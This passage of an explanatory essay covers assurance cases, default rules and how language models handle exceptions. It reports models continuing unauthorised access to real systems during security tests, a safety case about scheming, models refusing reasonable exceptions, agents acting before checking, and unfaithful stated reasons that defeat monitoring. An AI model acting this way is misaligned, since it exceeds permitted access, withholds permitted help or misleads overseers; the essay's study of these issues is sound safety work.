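This is the same kind of conditional that made the blue van's argument valid, so it proves little by itself. Assurance 2.0 therefore requires a written justification for each step, and a person must judge whether it is good enough. An argument counts as valid if its claims fit together properly, and as sound if people also judge its justifications and evidence to be good. This is weaker than ordinary soundness, because people can accept a false premise.

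Now somebody objects that the three parts may work today and fail next week. Assurance 2.0 treats this objection as a defeater of the sideclaim. The electrician can show that the bulb is a long-lasting LED, but he can't yet say how long the switch or the wiring will last. Because the objection is still open, both the sideclaim and the claim that the light is OK become "unsupported". To finish the case, he has to add an argument about how long the parts will last. Writing down the completeness premise helped because it gave the critic something to object to.

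Bloomfield and Rushby did not adopt non-monotonic logic to handle such objections. As Bloomfield and colleagues explain, that logic is meant for working out what to conclude when a rule has exceptions, as penguins are to the rule that birds fly. In an assurance case, a defeater is supposed to be temporary. The engineers either refute it or change the case, and perhaps the system too, until it no longer applies. They may also accept it as a small remaining risk. In the meantime, the software that checks the case only has to show which claims are in doubt.

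The method aims at "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no credible new information would change the judgement. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) approach this in four ways: logical soundness, probability, debate with critics, and the risks that remain. The usual probability calculation adds up the doubts about all the parts of a step. If each of the twenty conditions for the bridge route has a probability of 0.99, their doubts of 0.01 add up to a doubt of 0.20 about the conclusion. This is slightly more cautious than the 0.18 we get by multiplying the probabilities, and it is safe even if the conditions are not independent. Doubt about the sideclaim is added too, so if the designer is 95 per cent sure that the list is complete, the total rises to 0.25. The completeness premise then has its own probability, although nobody can measure it the way they might measure how often batteries fail.

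In *Eliminative Induction*, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein build confidence in a claim by removing reasons to doubt it, a method called eliminative argumentation. Bloomfield and colleagues trace the idea to Francis Bacon, who proposed in 1620 that one could establish a scientific theory by refuting every reason why it might be false. To show that the light is OK, the electrician would start from the claim that it is faulty, then rule out faults in the bulb, the switch and the wiring. Even a mathematical proof needs this kind of scrutiny when it forms part of an assurance case. The Software Engineering Institute's *Perfect Argument — Imperfect World* (2015) lists doubts about the claims, evidence and inferences that surround the proof.

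Logically, the two methods depend on the same completeness premise. The positive argument about the light needs the first of these conditionals, and the eliminative argument needs the second:

- If the bulb, the switch and the wiring are OK, the light is OK.
- If the light is not OK, then the bulb, the switch or the wiring is not OK.

Each is the contrapositive of the other, so a power cut would falsify both. The methods differ in how they prompt people to look for doubts. Asking how the light could fail may well bring more problems to mind than asking why it should work. Bloomfield and colleagues prefer positive arguments but accept that negative ones can help counter confirmation bias. They also cite reports that engineers have used eliminative arguments successfully on real systems, though this doesn't show that the engineers found more problems than they would have with a positive argument.

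*Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) defines confidence as "absence of doubt", which increases as doubts are eliminated. This is an odd way to measure confidence. A team that thinks of five doubts about the bridge route and eliminates them all has none left, while a team that thinks of fifty and eliminates forty-five still has five, even though its van is probably safer. Goodenough would presumably answer that an eliminative argument has to identify *all* the sources of doubt, but then somebody has to believe that the list is complete.

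### Reviewing the premises of AI safety cases

The software for Assurance 2.0 treats every step as sound unless somebody attaches a defeater to it. Its designers preferred this to having reviewers tick a box for each step, because a defeater can record what is wrong. This helps once somebody has found a fault, but until then a step that ten experts have examined looks the same as one that nobody has read. A reviewer in a hurry could assume that a valid argument is sound because it has no defeaters. Using ticks as well as defeaters would be an easy remedy.

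Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for the general danger that a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps a decision. They worry about this in safety cases for frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose models. These cases mostly argue that a finished model is safe to release because its developer has found nothing wrong with it. They point out that aircraft are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, not just because the planes didn't crash in tests. They want a safety case to grow out of a study of hazards that runs from design until the system is retired. A developer who infers "there is no fault" from "we found no fault" is using the same default as negation as failure.

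Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) add in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that safety cases can look coherent even when nobody has the understanding they are supposed to demonstrate. They say that pressure to release systems quickly and the use of AI to write the documents can lead to this.

There is also evidence that explicit premises help reviewers who do look closely. In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, examined it using Assurance 2.0. The core of the argument is roughly this:

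- A misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of a top human expert and a basic awareness of its own situation.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.
- So Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm by scheming.

In this simplified form the argument is valid, so a critic has to attack a premise. The first premise depends on the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind described its evidence for this claim as threat modelling and examples, but the reviewers found only a short analogy with human employees. They offered two counterexamples, neither of which required stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that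 sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

CrowdStrike is a good counterexample. Knight Capital is a weaker one because the reviewers define severe harm as losses above $1 billion or large numbers of deaths or injuries. They supplied this definition because DeepMind's paper did not give one. Both incidents were accidents, but if one bad change can do that much damage, someone who intended the damage would presumably need only enough stealth to get one bad change accepted.

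DeepMind supported the second premise by testing the model on tasks that call for stealth or situational awareness. The reviewers thought the results moderately supported the claim that the model does not reliably show these abilities on such tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it would lack them in actual use. They also pointed out that developers are trying to give their models some of these abilities, which make the products more useful. The premise may therefore become false, and the reviewers wanted the safety case to specify what behaviour would show that it had.

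The reviewers also found missing sideclaims, and defeaters that DeepMind had listed but not resolved. They called the case unusually explicit about its structure, and they probably could not have criticised a bare assurance of safety in such detail. But the review took six people about a day a week for three months. Checking only that the conclusion followed from the premises would have revealed none of these problems.

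### Premises that nobody rechecked

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up less than a minute after launch. Lions (1996), in *ARIANE 5 Flight 501 Failure*, the report of the official inquiry, traces the accident to software that had worked well on Ariane 4:

1. The rocket had two inertial reference systems, which measured its attitude and movement. Both ran the same software, including a function that aligned them before launch.
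2. On Ariane 4 this function kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off, so that the crew could quickly restart a countdown interrupted at the last moment. Ariane 5 had no use for this, but its engineers kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software.
3. The software's designers had found seven variables that could cause an error if they became too large. They protected four. They left the other three unprotected to limit the computer's workload, after reasoning that these were physically limited or had a large margin of safety.
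4. One of the three depended on horizontal velocity. It could not reach its limit on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, and about 37 seconds into the flight sequence the variable exceeded the limit.
5. The backup system failed first, and the active one failed about a twentieth of a second later. The main computer mistook diagnostic data for flight data and swung the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

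The engineers carried over from Ariane 4 the premise that this variable would stay below its limit, which was false for Ariane 5. This fits the claim that a failure traces to a false statement, but the investigators found the fault by using flight data, the memory of the two recovered units, the code and simulations, not by going through a list of premises. They also found other faults, including an alignment function that was running unnecessarily and tests that never used Ariane 5's trajectory.

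The assumption was once explicit, since the project partners had agreed to it at several contractual levels. But the investigators found no direct reference in the code to the reasons for it, and with so many documents, the assumption was "essentially obscured, though not deliberately, from any external review". The partners had also agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the requirements for the reference systems. A reader of the specification would therefore have found neither the limit on the variable nor the trajectory that exceeded it.

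Lions and his colleagues thought that requiring engineers to declare the software's limits would have exposed the conflict. This is a strong argument for explicit premises, as long as people state them where somebody will compare them with the current facts. The case is also a warning about reviews, since all the major partners and some outside experts reviewed the project and none noticed the problem. The investigators recommended that reviewers consider the substance of arguments, not just check that the verifications were done, and that they give justification documents the same attention as code.

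An explicit premise can still be false. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company's models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during security tests, after a prompt wrongly told them they had no internet access. According to the report, the models mostly acted on the false belief that everything they could reach was part of the test, but in some runs a model continued after recognising that a system was real.

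### Inspecting default rules

A reviewer can inspect default rules too. In the answer set program for the bridge, each exception has its own line. After a failure, an explanation from s(CASP) would help an investigator at least as much as learning that the premise "nothing else is abnormal" was false.

It is harder to review the rules one at a time, because they can interact. Suppose the bridge can take only one of the fleet's two vans each morning:

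```
van1 :- not van2.
van2 :- not van1.
```

Each van takes the bridge if the program cannot derive that the other one does. Tudor and colleagues give a pair of rules with this form, which has two stable models. Here, van 1 crosses in one model and van 2 crosses in the other, so the dispatcher can choose. Then the fleet buys a third van and the programmer extends the pattern:

```
van1 :- not van2.
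van2 :- not van3.
van3 :- not van1.
```

This program has no stable model. If van 1 crosses, van 3 does not, so van 2 does, and then the rule for van 1 doesn't apply. If van 1 does not cross, van 3 does, so van 2 does not, and then the rule for van 1 applies. Yet each line looks as reasonable as before. Adding a fourth van to the pattern would produce stable models again, but in each of them two vans would cross the bridge, which has room for only one.

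Explicit premises can interact badly too. If we rewrite the three rules as "if and only if" statements, in the style of Reiter's axioms, they contradict each other and so entail everything, including that all three vans cross. The designer should therefore check the axioms for consistency. But because the logic is monotonic, once the reviewer has established that a set of axioms never allows two vans on the bridge, this will still follow however many axioms are added. With default rules, she would have to check again after each addition.

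This seems to be the best safety argument for monotonic logic in particular, since people can state premises clearly in either kind of logic. But the guarantee covers only what follows from the axioms, and a new axiom may be false. It also doesn't apply when a designer replaces an axiom, as the flat battery required.

### Acting by default and refusing by default

An agent with explicit premises can also refuse to act on a premise that nobody has proved. Assurance 2.0 is strict about this. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) explains that the top claim of a safety case has no support until engineers have dismissed each potential defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. The paper also proposes a way to decide which defeaters to tackle first, because new ones may appear once a system is in use.

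The software counts a defeater as false once somebody accepts it as a residual risk, even if nobody has refuted it. The engineer is supposed to justify accepting it, but one who is short of time could turn a refusal into an approval with a weak justification. Reviewers would do well to read those justifications first.

The Ariane investigators found that the engineers had considered software correct until somebody showed it was faulty. The investigators preferred to assume that software is faulty until the best accepted methods can show that it is correct.

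Whether such caution is worthwhile depends on the loss from each kind of mistake. Suppose, with invented figures, that something is wrong with the bridge route on 2 per cent of mornings, and that a quarter of these exceptions are of kinds the designer did not list. Taking the bridge despite an exception loses 1,000 units, and going upstream when the bridge would have been fine loses 10.

An agent that acts by default takes the bridge unless it detects an exception, and it detects half of the listed ones. An agent that refuses by default takes the bridge only when it has proved that no listed exception holds, which it can do on 60 per cent of the mornings when that is true. Over 10,000 mornings, they do as follows:

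| | Acts by default | Refuses by default |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the bridge despite a listed exception | 75 | 0 |
| Takes the bridge despite an unlisted exception | 50 | 30 |
| Goes upstream needlessly | 0 | 3,920 |
| Total cost | 125,000 | 69,200 |
| Average cost per morning | 12.5 | 6.92 |

Refusing by default is clearly better here. But if the loss from a needless trip upstream is 30 instead of 10, refusing by default loses 14.76 per morning, while acting by default still loses 12.5. The two policies are equally good when the loss from a needless trip is about 24.

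With the original costs, an agent that never took the bridge would lose 9.8 per morning, which is less than an agent that acts by default. So about half of the improvement from 12.5 to 6.92 comes from caution that requires no reasoning. If the agent that acts by default could detect nine tenths of the listed exceptions, its loss would fall to 6.5, so buying a camera might help the fleet more than changing the policy.

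Unlisted exceptions harm both agents. Under either policy, about one in 200 crossings meets one, because proving that the listed exceptions are absent doesn't make unlisted ones any less likely. The cautious agent meets fewer of them only because it takes the bridge less often.

A designer can write either policy in either kind of logic. In an answer set program with two listed exceptions, the first of these rules acts by default and the second refuses by default:

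```
bridge :- not closed, not ice.
bridge :- -closed, -ice.
```

The first rule needs only a lack of proof that there is a closure or ice, while the second needs proof that there is neither. Permissive and prohibitive closure differ in the same way. With explicit premises, the agent that acts by default assumes that the only exceptions that hold are those it has detected, and deduces its recommendation from that assumption. The agent that refuses by default deduces its recommendation only from what it has proved about the listed exceptions, but it still has to assume that there are no unlisted ones.

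Assurance 2.0 combines the two policies. The developers of its software translate assurance cases into programs for s(CASP), which *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) uses to analyse them. In Bloomfield and colleagues' translation, a claim with a defeater attached holds only if the program can prove the defeater false. The method therefore accepts by default until somebody raises a doubt, and then refuses by default. Each step of the argument is meant to be deductive, but the assessment as a whole is non-monotonic, because a new doubt can remove the support for the top claim even though every original premise remains.

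Refusing can itself be dangerous. The reference systems on Ariane 5 detected the error in their software, and their specification required them to shut down their processors in response to any such error. The investigators concluded that the decision to shut down finally proved fatal, because a system could not work out the rocket's attitude again afterward. The designers had been thinking of random hardware faults, which a backup can handle, but the backup had the same software fault. The inquiry recommended that such sensors never stop sending their best available data.

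At ten o'clock, the van's agent can refuse the bridge with little loss because the upstream crossing will still get the vaccine there by noon. After half past ten it won't, so a needless refusal makes the vaccine late, and the loss is 1,000, the same as for a failed crossing. If the agent still refused by default, the average loss from needless refusals alone would be 392 per morning, compared with 20 if it took the bridge every morning without checking anything.

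## How language models handle exceptions to rules and plans

The designer of a symbolic agent can work out from its rules what it will do when the bridge closes. Many newer agents instead run on large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. A language model has no fixed consequence relation. Any rules it has are spread across billions of numbers that nobody can read as premises. It may drop a recommendation after one report of a flood but keep it after another report that means the same thing.

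A useful test of a language model is whether it withdraws a recommendation when new information defeats it, and keeps the recommendation when the information is irrelevant. This is more useful than asking whether the model is monotonic. The model has to do both, because an agent that abandoned its plan at every piece of news would pass the first half of the test but never complete a plan.

### Answering again after each new fact

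*DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) presents a program that generates conversations to test both abilities. Each conversation opens with general rules and facts about invented things, such as Kitylu and Atool, so that a model can't rely on what it has read about real ones. New facts then arrive one at a time, and after each the model answers yes, no or unknown to whether a certain conclusion holds. Some conversations test default rules, and in these the model also labels each new fact as strengthening the conclusion, weakening it or having no effect. Others test inheritance, where a category passes its properties down to its subcategories unless something blocks them. A fixed procedure determines the right answers by tracing paths through a graph of the rules and facts.

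The researchers ran 900 conversations, with 18,390 questions in all, on nine models. To measure confirmation bias, they took the points where a model had just answered "yes" and compared its accuracy after a fact that supported the conclusion with its accuracy after one that defeated it. The table gives the difference in percentage points. The last column shows how often a model kept its first answer in default-rule conversations where the right answer changed.

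| Model | Gap, default rules | Gap, inheritance | Stuck to its first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 94 | 25 | 43% |
| GPT-5-mini | 67 | 0 | 2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67 | 30 | 48% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 60 | 32 | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 55 | 36 | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22 | 48 | 12% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 9 | 25 | 5% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 8 | 18 | 12% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 1 | 7 | 3% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | −1 | 31 | 3% |

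In the default-rule conversations, GPT-5.1 answered correctly after only 3.5 per cent of the defeating facts, but it was very good at ignoring irrelevant ones. In the inheritance conversations with branching categories, it wrongly changed its answer after fewer than 1 per cent of irrelevant facts, while Llama 3.1 8B did so after 36 per cent. When a conclusion had already failed, Llama 3.1 70B labelled negative-sounding but irrelevant facts as weakening it 84 per cent of the time.

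GPT-5-mini did badly immediately after a defeating fact, but it almost always changed its first answer by the end of the conversation. A late change would be little help in the van example, because the van has to turn back by 10:15.

Qwen3-32B's bias almost disappeared in its "thinking" mode, in which it writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. But reasoning first doesn't reliably remove the bias, because GPT-5-mini also does this and had one of the largest gaps. The order of the questions also affected the results, although no consequence relation depends on it. When the researchers asked for the label before the answer, the gap for Gemma 4 26B-A4B went from −1 to 26 points.

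These results show how models answer questions, not how they act. A wrong "yes" has no consequences in these tests, and the model can't contact anyone to check. Sadhu and colleagues did not test people on the same conversations. They also tested no Claude or Gemini models and no OpenAI model newer than GPT-5.1, which they ran without extended reasoning.

### Finding every point of attack

A model may detect that a recommendation has failed but be unable to identify what is wrong with it. *ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 1,440 problems in ASPIC+, the framework that defines undermining, rebutting and undercutting attacks. A separate program generates the problems and checks the answers.

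In one of the twelve tasks, the model gets a set of premises and rules and a claim they don't justify. It succeeds only if it lists every point where the claim's support breaks down, with the attacker and the kind of attack. Some problems also require it to explain why an attacker survives a counterattack. In one example, the claim's support fails in three places: a stronger premise undermines one of its premises, one of its rules is undercut, and another argument rebuts an intermediate conclusion.

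In another task, the model predicts which claims will change status after an update. The model also translates an English description into ASPIC+, and succeeds if its version gives every statement the same status as the original. For some of the 18 models, the table shows the percentage of problems each solved completely at its best overall setting.

| Model | Finding the attacks | Predicting an update's effects | Translating | All twelve tasks |
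|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 57.5 | 86.7 | 99.2 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 60.8 | 64.2 | 97.5 | 62.9 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 50.8 | 46.7 | 67.5 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 50.0 | 24.2 | 34.2 | 39.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 35.0 | 10.0 | 84.2 | 35.1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 20.0 | 5.0 | 14.2 | 29.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 25.8 | 6.7 | 50.8 | 27.3 |

The best model overall, Gemini 3.8 Flash, missed or misdescribed something in more than two fifths of the diagnoses, though its average score with partial credit was about 94 out of 100. In the analysis tasks, 83 per cent of the failed answers from 20 model settings contained at least one wrong judgement, and only 6 of 11,671 were correct answers in the wrong layout. Models also did worse as the arguments became more intricate. GPT-OSS 120B solved 45 per cent of problems in the first five of the fifteen levels and 16 per cent in the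 last five.

Missing one of three attacks may do no harm at first, because any one of them can be enough to stop the van, but it causes harm once somebody resolves the others. Suppose the map feed is stale and the bridge authority has also banned the load. An agent that has noticed only the stale feed will phone to ask whether the bridge is open, hear that it is, and send the van across despite the ban.

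Deveci and colleagues also used their checking program to train a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, by rewarding correct answers. Its success rate on new problems rose from 20 to 53 per cent. The rate rose from 24 to 80 per cent on tasks where the model changes a theory to attack or defend a claim, but only from 16 to 27 per cent on analysis tasks. On Belief-R, a separate test of whether models revise earlier conclusions, the model almost never revised them when it should have, either before or after training.

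Most of the problems consist of symbols such as "fl4", and the answers have no consequences. Deveci and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not apply to natural language. They did not test Claude or OpenAI's proprietary models.

### Limits that people would bend

In both of these benchmarks, somebody has already decided what counts as an exception. DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025), in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, study cases where the rule mentions no exception but people might make one anyway. In one, a friend baking a birthday cake asks you to buy flour for no more than $10, and you have to decide whether to buy it when the cheapest flour costs $10.01.

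Of the people who saw this version, 92 per cent would buy the flour. The models almost always refused. The researchers wrote ten such scenarios, each with six degrees of violation, and compared 303 people in the United States with 13 models:

- from OpenAI, o1, o3-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini;
- from Anthropic, Claude Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5;
- from Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Flash and Flash Lite;
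- from Meta, Llama 3.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout.

In all 60 cases, people were significantly more willing than OpenAI's models to make an exception. The same was true of Anthropic's models in 58 cases, Meta's in 55 and Google's in 48. People also considered how serious the violation was. Only 9 per cent would deliver a pizza to a customer 15 miles outside the delivery area, but 60 per cent would deliver to one 0.01 miles outside it. The models mostly refused in both cases.

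In one scenario, a shop accepts returns only in original condition, and a customer's shirt was torn when it arrived. Nearly three quarters of people would accept the return. The o1 model answered that the shirt was not in its original condition and so did not meet the policy. This deduction is valid, but people seem to read the policy as a default rule meant for customers who damage their shirts.

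The models were not necessarily wrong when they disagreed with the majority. The participants and models could answer only yes or no, but a sensible shopper might phone the friend. In one refusal, GPT-4o suggested not buying the flour and telling the friend about the price.

The researchers tried several ways of making the models more like people. Telling them to apply an ethical theory, such as consequentialism or virtue ethics, made little difference. Having GPT-4o-mini reason step by step reduced the average difference between its refusal rate and people's from 45 to 41 percentage points. Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on examples, worked much better. These are the average differences afterwards:

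| Further training | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6 | 37.4 |
| People's yes-or-no answers | 29.3 | 16.2 |
| People's answers with explanations | 15.9 | 21.9 |
| Answers with explanations, from other scenarios | 23.6 | 15.8 |

The GPT-4o figures are not strictly comparable because OpenAI's system rejected much of the training material. The yes-or-no row covers four scenarios with 303 examples each, and the row below it covers five scenarios with 50 each. DiSorbo and colleagues conclude that explanations were critical for GPT-4o. For Gemini, however, answers alone worked slightly better than answers with explanations on the same scenarios.

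The measure also puts models that answer consistently at a disadvantage when people disagree. A model that always approved the delivery just outside the area would agree with most people, but it would count as 40 points away from them because 40 per cent of people refused. The researchers ran most of the untrained models at a setting that makes their answers nearly identical every time, while the trained models gave more varied answers, which helps them match a divided population. When the researchers removed this variation, the models trained on yes-or-no answers still refused much less often than untrained ones, in 54 per cent of cases for GPT-4o and 62 per cent for Gemini. The training therefore had an effect, but the table probably overstates it.

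The result in the last row may be useful in a shop but harmful at a bridge, because a model that learned from the flour example that a small excess is harmless might apply the lesson to a weight limit. The researchers accept that rigid rule-following is sometimes preferable, for example where an exception would have serious legal consequences. They also checked that the trained models responded to the degree of violation and had not merely become more lenient. But a van slightly over the limit is a minor violation by degree, and how serious it is depends on why the limit exists. It is also unclear how current models would do, since the study covers nothing newer than the Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 4 families.

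### Agents that act before they check

An agent that can use tools may cause harm before it gives any answer. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents asked to cancel a user's flight and rebook a window seat on the next one. Some cancel the flight first, discover that there is no suitable seat, and then report that the rebooking failed, leaving the user without a flight. A planner that listed an available seat as a precondition for cancelling would have checked for one first.

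The researchers built 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. The two tasks in a pair differ in one detail of the instruction, the tools or the environment, which makes it right to act in one task and wrong in the other. For example, a user asks for a briefing on a policy document whose approved version should be from 2024, but the official registry gives the year as 2025. The agent should refuse or ask for clarification. In other pairs, a needed tool is missing or fails, or a risk emerges only after the agent has started work.

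An agent gets credit only if it handles both tasks in a pair correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The best of the 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, managed 59.5 per cent, and 13 of them scored below 50. The others were:

- six OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.5;
- Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7;
- Gemini 3 Flash;
- two DeepSeek models (V3.2 and V4 Pro), GPT-OSS-120B, GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5.

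Being good at carrying out tasks did not make a model much better at knowing when to stop.

Some failures in this test are not harmful actions. About half of the pairs ask only for information, and an agent that stops without explaining itself also fails, although nobody may be worse off. Each model tried each task only once, and another language model, GPT-5.4, judged the replies. But a program checked the agents' actions directly whenever a task involved changing something, so the finding about the cancelled flight does not depend on GPT-5.4's judgment.

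Many of these failures involve a missing precondition. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) constructs impossible tasks on the same principle, such as making tea when there is no cup. A symbolic planner with a complete list of objects would find no plan, but a language model has to detect that something is missing.

A language model may also have to question its assumption that a list is complete. *ACCORD* (2026) describes an agent that has to delete a payment card from several apps. It deletes the card from one and assumes, without checking, that no other app has stored it. The agent could have checked this premise in seconds, unlike the premise that nothing else can stop the van.

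None of these tests shows what a language-model agent does when somebody changes an instruction halfway through, as users did with the rule-based SocialBot. The exceptions study doesn't show this either, because its models answered single questions and didn't carry out any actions.

### Having a solver apply the rules

One response is to let the language model do the reading and leave the logic to a solver, a program that applies formal rules. Nananukul, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LOGicalThought*, combine the two to answer questions about long documents such as contracts and tax law. Their system, LogT, gets a document, a scenario and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows, conflicts with the text or is left open. It works as follows:

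1. A language model picks out the relevant rules and summarises them, along with the facts of the scenario, as a graph of simple relations.
2. The model translates the graph into a program for ErgoAI, a solver that handles default rules and lets some rules override others.
3. A script corrects common errors of syntax. ErgoAI then discards any lines that it still can't process and runs the rest.
4. The language model reads the graph, the surviving program and the solver's answers, and makes the final decision.

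The researchers tested this on contracts, tax law, clinical trials and the rules of Dungeons & Dragons, using Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Claude 3.5 Haiku, o3-mini and DeepSeek R1. They report an average improvement of 4.4 percentage points over the best alternative way of prompting the same model, and about 11.8 points over the average alternative, but that average includes a version in which the model isn't given the document.

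Weaker models generally gained the most from LogT. On tax law, Mistral 7B rose from 65 to 72 per cent, while o3-mini did slightly better with a few worked examples than with LogT (72 per cent against 70). On questions about exceptions, LogT beat the best alternative by at most 5.5 points, and on contracts it scored 0.8 points lower. All six models are now old, so these figures are weak evidence about whether a current model would benefit.

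The risk in step 3 depends on the kind of logic. Suppose the model correctly translates the rule that vans normally arrive but makes a mistake in the line that makes a closed bridge an exception. If the solver discards that line, the program will predict that a van arrives even when the bridge is closed, because deleting a line from a program with default rules can add conclusions. In a purely deductive program, deleting a line can only remove conclusions, so the agent might fail to justify a good route but would not gain a justification for a bad one. Nananukul and colleagues recognise that discarded lines may contain important information, which is one reason the model receives more than the solver's answers in step 4.

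In a hybrid system, a solver can correct errors in inference but not in translation. On ArgGYM, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite translated 84 per cent of the descriptions correctly but predicted the effects of only 10 per cent of the updates, so it would probably do much better if a solver made the predictions. GPT-OSS 120B got only 14 per cent of the translations completely right. In most cases, a solver would therefore draw valid conclusions from incorrect rules, and its derivations would look as convincing as those from correct ones.

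Even the good translation scores may overstate the model's ability. The descriptions in ArgGYM come from sentence templates, and the model is told which status certain claims should have, so it can check its work. A real notice from the bridge authority would not include such hints.

In LogT, errors can also arise after the solver has finished, because the language model gives the final answer. The researchers compared LogT with ordinary step-by-step reasoning on cases where the two methods gave different answers, and had a language model judge the written reasoning. LogT reasoned correctly but gave a wrong final answer in 28 per cent of these cases, compared with 41 per cent for step-by-step reasoning. An agent that took its decision straight from the solver would avoid this type of error, but it could not recover from a bad translation.

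### Whether a stated premise decides the answer

Suppose a model recommends the bridge "because the map feed shows it open". The dispatcher will assume that the recommendation will change if the feed does. Researchers call a stated reason *faithful* if it helped produce the answer. A truth maintenance system guarantees this because it accepts a conclusion only as long as the recorded premises support it. A language model, however, generates its reasons as more text, and its choice doesn't have to depend on them.

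When DiSorbo and colleagues told GPT-4o to reason as a consequentialist, it refused to buy the flour because going over the limit might upset the friend. When told to reason from duties, it refused because it had to obey the instruction whatever the consequences. When told to use virtue ethics, it refused on grounds of trustworthiness. Someone could hold all three views, but here the reasons changed with the prompt while the answer stayed the same, so the answer probably didn't depend on any of them.

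The DERELAB results also show that models can label a defeating fact correctly and still give the wrong answer about the conclusion. GPT-5-mini correctly labelled 95 per cent of the defeating facts as weakening the conclusion, but gave the right answer after only 20 per cent of them. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 85 and 15 per cent. The models gave the label *after* the answer, so they may not have seen the problem when they answered. When Sadhu and colleagues asked for the label first, Gemma 4 31B's labelling accuracy fell from 97 to 26 per cent. At least for that model, the label doesn't seem to report an assessment that the model had already made and could have used in its answer.

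Training a model to give better reasons may not solve this. After fine-tuning on people's explanations, the models in the exceptions study wrote explanations that scored as almost identical in meaning to people's on a standard measure. This shows they had learned to write such explanations, but it doesn't show that the explanations guided their choices. Gemini came at least as close to people's choices after training on answers alone as it did after training on explanations.

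All of this evidence is indirect. A direct test would change the stated premise, keep everything else the same and see whether the answer changed. If the feed showed the bridge closed and the model still recommended it, this time because it was the shortest route, the choice did not depend on the feed. The tester should also change details the model didn't mention, such as the order of the routes. Nananukul and colleagues, citing 2023 research on unfaithful explanations, point out that a correct answer doesn't show that the reasoning given for it was correct. The dispatcher can therefore learn very little from one good recommendation about which premises to watch.

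An unfaithful premise is useless as a monitoring point for two reasons. Suppose the model really chose the bridge because it came first in the list of routes. At 10:05 the feed changes to "closed" and the monitor alerts the model, but the model gives another reason for using the bridge and the van stays on that route. The next day somebody sorts the list differently, and the model switches to the upstream crossing. No monitor responds, because none of the model's stated premises has changed.

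A designer can avoid this problem by making the action depend on the premise, regardless of what produced the recommendation. A separate program could refuse to release any van for the bridge unless the feed showed that the bridge was open, much as SocialBot's permission check decides whether a plan may run. The dispatcher would then have good reason to monitor the feed, even if the model's explanations were made up. But the program can check only the premises written into it. If the recommendation also depends on the vaccine staying cold on the way, and neither the model's output nor the designer's program includes that premise, nobody will monitor the temperature.
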